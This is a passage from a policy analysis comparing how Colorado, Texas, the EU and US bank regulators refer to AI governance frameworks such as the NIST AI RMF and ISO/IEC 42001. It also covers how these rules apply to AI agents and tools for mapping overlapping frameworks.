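The new law names neither NIST nor ISO/IEC 42001. It also drops the required risk programme, the yearly impact assessment and the defence based on a framework. Instead, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This right to correct violations expires in 2030.

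The legislature kept some ways to reuse existing work, but these depend on other laws. For example, a lender's notice under federal credit law can also serve as its Colorado notice if it meets both laws' requirements. Schools can use the procedures they already have under FERPA, the federal law on student records.

Several of the new duties are easier to check than the ones they replaced. An auditor can count 30 days, whereas deciding whether risk management is "reasonable" takes judgement. The law also defines meaningful human review as review by someone who has training and the authority to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence, and does "not default to the system output". The 2024 Act required human review of appeals where technically feasible, but without these conditions. The last condition is difficult to test, though an auditor could start with the override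 rates that IMDA suggests tracking.

Like the EU AI Act, the new law can cover agents without naming them. It covers an agent that decides on loan applications, but generally not one that writes code or sorts customer service requests.

The attorney general has to write detailed rules by the day the law takes effect. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the October draft differs unnecessarily from similar federal and state frameworks. For example, the draft would make companies name each source of personal data, while Colorado's privacy law uses categories. The Chamber asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties begin.

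The comments also criticise the draft's presumption about influence. Suppose an agent recommends rejecting a loan, and an employee who has seen the recommendation checks the documents independently and reaches the same conclusion. The draft would presume that the agent materially influenced the decision, although the lender could rebut this with evidence of the independent review. Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. The Chamber has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the example shows why two auditors could disagree about whether the law covers a particular agent.

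Companies still face more than one set of rules after the removal of the named frameworks. California's regulations on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law, and IAPP describes the thresholds for coverage as "vastly different". A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay Colorado's start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

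### How Texas uses a NIST profile

Texas still gives a voluntary framework a narrow legal effect. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) bans certain uses of AI, such as deploying a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, but doesn't require companies to run a risk programme. Tech Policy Press reports that the original bill would have regulated high-risk systems extensively, but legislators narrowed it.

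A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation in one of four ways: feedback, testing (including adversarial testing), following state guidelines or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to the AI RMF, or with another recognised framework. The other three don't require a framework. Even full compliance with the profile doesn't protect a company that never discovers its violation.

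| | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 | Texas, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks named | NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 | None | NIST Generative AI Profile |
| Must companies run a risk programme? | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |
| Legal benefit of following a framework | Helps justify the risk programme; forms part of a defence | None | Protection for violations found by internal review |
| Condition for other frameworks | Recognised and at least as strict as the Act, or chosen by the attorney general | – | Recognised |
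| Takes effect | Never | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

The protection could be worth a lot, because Texas can fine a company between $80,000 and $200,000 for each violation it can't correct, and up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. But substantial compliance is hard to define here. Dhiman counts more than two hundred suggested actions in the profile, and the statute doesn't specify how many a company must carry out.

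The 2024 Colorado Act and the Texas law both refer to the newest version of the NIST document. NIST could therefore change what protects a company in Texas by revising the NIST profile, without a vote by the legislature. This keeps the law current, but a company that was protected under one version might have to change its controls to stay protected under the next. If NIST added guidance on agents, it would immediately have some legal weight in Texas.

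### Late standards and later duties in the EU

The EU AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and relies on European standards bodies to work out the details. A company that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's *Official Journal* gets a presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, and a company can show compliance in another way. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption.

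This arrangement works only if the standards are ready before the duties begin, and many were still confidential drafts in early 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed tying the two together in a package called the Digital Omnibus. High-risk duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final deadlines in case they never were. The law the EU adopted turned those final deadlines into fixed dates.

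| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Cooley reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the first group of high-risk duties would have started. National Law Review warns companies not to treat the change as a general pause. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Office gains a larger role in enforcement.

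Fixed dates make planning easier but bring back the original problem if the standards are late again. A company using an agent to screen job applicants would then have to satisfy the Act's general wording in December 2027 without a standard to follow. It could still comply, but it would not have the presumption of compliance that comes with following a standard.

### How the Act applies to an agent

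Nannini and colleagues argue that agents count as AI systems under the Act. If they do, the harder question is which duties apply, because these depend mostly on an agent's intended purpose. For example, an agent built to rank job applicants is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but one built to book interview rooms is not.

A general office assistant is harder to classify. Its developer may market it for email and scheduling, and a manager may then ask it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the developer's duties. The employer could therefore become responsible for technical documentation and risk management without changing any code. An agent may need only a new instruction to start ranking applicants, whereas with ordinary software someone usually has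 to build or buy a recruitment tool first.

According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. These could settle some cases, but Dhiman still sees a widening gap between the Act and agentic AI.

A company might also gain the presumption of conformity without having dealt with OWASP's agent threats if the final harmonised standard on cybersecurity omits them, as Nannini and colleagues found the drafts did. In that case, new content in a voluntary framework would make a practical difference, but only if the standards bodies adopted it.

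### Bank supervisors leave agents out

US bank regulators faced a similar choice in April 2026, when they revised their guidance on model risk (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve) and could have extended the older practices to agents. They left generative and agentic AI out. The guidance is not a statute, but banks take it seriously because examiners use it.

Hsu and colleagues argue that this made an existing problem worse. Regulators have no shared vocabulary for discussing agent risk with banks and have limited ability to compare agents across banks or spot outliers. Hsu and colleagues expect that if an agent caused serious harm before a shared framework existed, regulators would respond with crude rules that also held back useful agents. This forecast supports their case for the reporting format they propose.

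The exclusion could also have affected banks in Colorado. The state's 2024 Act treated a bank as fully compliant if examiners supervised it under guidance on high-risk AI that was at least as strict as the Act and required regular audits for discrimination. SR 26-2 could not have qualified as such guidance for a lending agent, because it doesn't cover agents. A gap in one framework can therefore remove an exemption in another, and readers would have to compare the two documents to notice.

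### The White House accord

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Auditors could start work a month before the minimum standards are due, so they would need other criteria at first. If each company and its auditor chose their own, the first results would be hard to compare. The later standards could fix this by building on an existing catalogue such as SP 800-53 and stating exactly what they add, or they could create another partly overlapping framework.

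### What regulators look for

The laws in Colorado, Texas and the EU suggest that a publisher's standing matters more to lawmakers than new content. The two states named documents only from NIST and ISO. Both also allowed others that were "nationally or internationally recognized", which is largely a test of reputation, and Colorado let its attorney general choose a framework. The EU relies on official standards bodies, and a standard must match the Act's requirements to support a presumption of conformity.

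A framework's age seems to matter less. Colorado's governor signed the 2024 Act five months after ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, so the standard did not need a long record. The bank regulators' decision suggests that the age of the technology may matter more, since they had decades of experience with model risk but did not want to apply it to agents yet.

The evidence on checkability is mixed. Texas legislators preferred NIST documents, which have no certificates, to ISO/IEC 42001, which has them. If they had cared most about proof, they would probably have preferred the ISO standard. Colorado's replacement law contains more duties with clear tests, but its legislators wrote those duties themselves instead of finding a more checkable framework.

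These are only a few decisions, and the laws don't record why legislators chose one document over another. Familiarity or lobbying could also explain the pattern. But in none of these cases did a regulator adopt an agent framework because it contained a requirement that older documents lacked.

There is also little evidence that having many frameworks delays regulation. The EU postponed its duties largely because the standards meant to support them weren't ready, so the problem there was too few usable documents. Colorado's delay followed a lawsuit and industry criticism, and the bank regulators cited how quickly the technology was changing. Fragmentation may have made any of these decisions harder, but proving it would require records of officials waiting because they could not choose between frameworks.

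The case is stronger for effects on supervision after a law is in force. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that competing lists of risks make it hard for regulators to compare audits by different providers. Hsu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with agents at banks. Both teams are promoting their own solutions, but the problem is plausible because an agent can pass one framework's threshold and fail another's.

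### Tools for mapping the landscape

One response is to map frameworks instead of merging them. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a discussion of three tools for doing this, held at a forum involving the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The tools come from *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft report that the non-profit Partnership on AI released for comment.

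- The AI Governance Stack sorts documents by how abstract they are. It grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025.
- The AI Governance Map sorts them by subject, such as safety or transparency.
- Anchors and Hooks records how they connect. An anchor is a document that others build on, and a hook is one that builds on an anchor.

The reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, is both an anchor for documents on identifying risks and a hook where it connects to the EU AI Act's transparency duties.

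The report argues that well-connected frameworks can form a coherent system without becoming identical. Most participants agreed that the number of documents is not itself the problem. Some thought that reconciling overlapping duties takes effort away from improving practices, especially at small organisations. Others warned that harmonising everything could leave only the weakest common rules. The forum kept speakers anonymous, so readers can't tell whether a view came from a regulator or a company.

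The tools would help a regulator find related documents before writing a new one, but they are less useful for judging what the new one adds. Two frameworks can share a layer of the stack and a subject on the map while requiring different things. Anchors and Hooks is more useful for this because it records when one document builds on another, but a hook might copy its anchor, narrow it or add a new duty. Labelling each link with a relation type, and linking individual requirements rather than whole documents, would show which of these a hook does.

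Participants also suggested mapping national frameworks to the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the G7's code of conduct. They expected this to show companies that complying with one largely satisfies the others. Anyone making such a map should test that claim rather than assume it. In Colorado, whether following one framework was enough depended on whether the text said "or" or "and".

One participant proposed making legal rules compatible, a more modest goal than making frameworks interchangeable. Technical systems need common formats to exchange information, but laws are compatible as long as a company can follow each jurisdiction's rules while each jurisdiction keeps its own policy. For example, two countries could agree on how to log an agent's actions and still disagree about which actions need human approval.

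One suggestion from the discussion was that governments could agree on the steps for governing agents, such as listing in advance the high-risk actions an agent must not take, and let each jurisdiction decide what goes on the list. Software would block those actions while the agent runs and keep a record for auditors. Regulators could then check compliance without first agreeing on every threshold.
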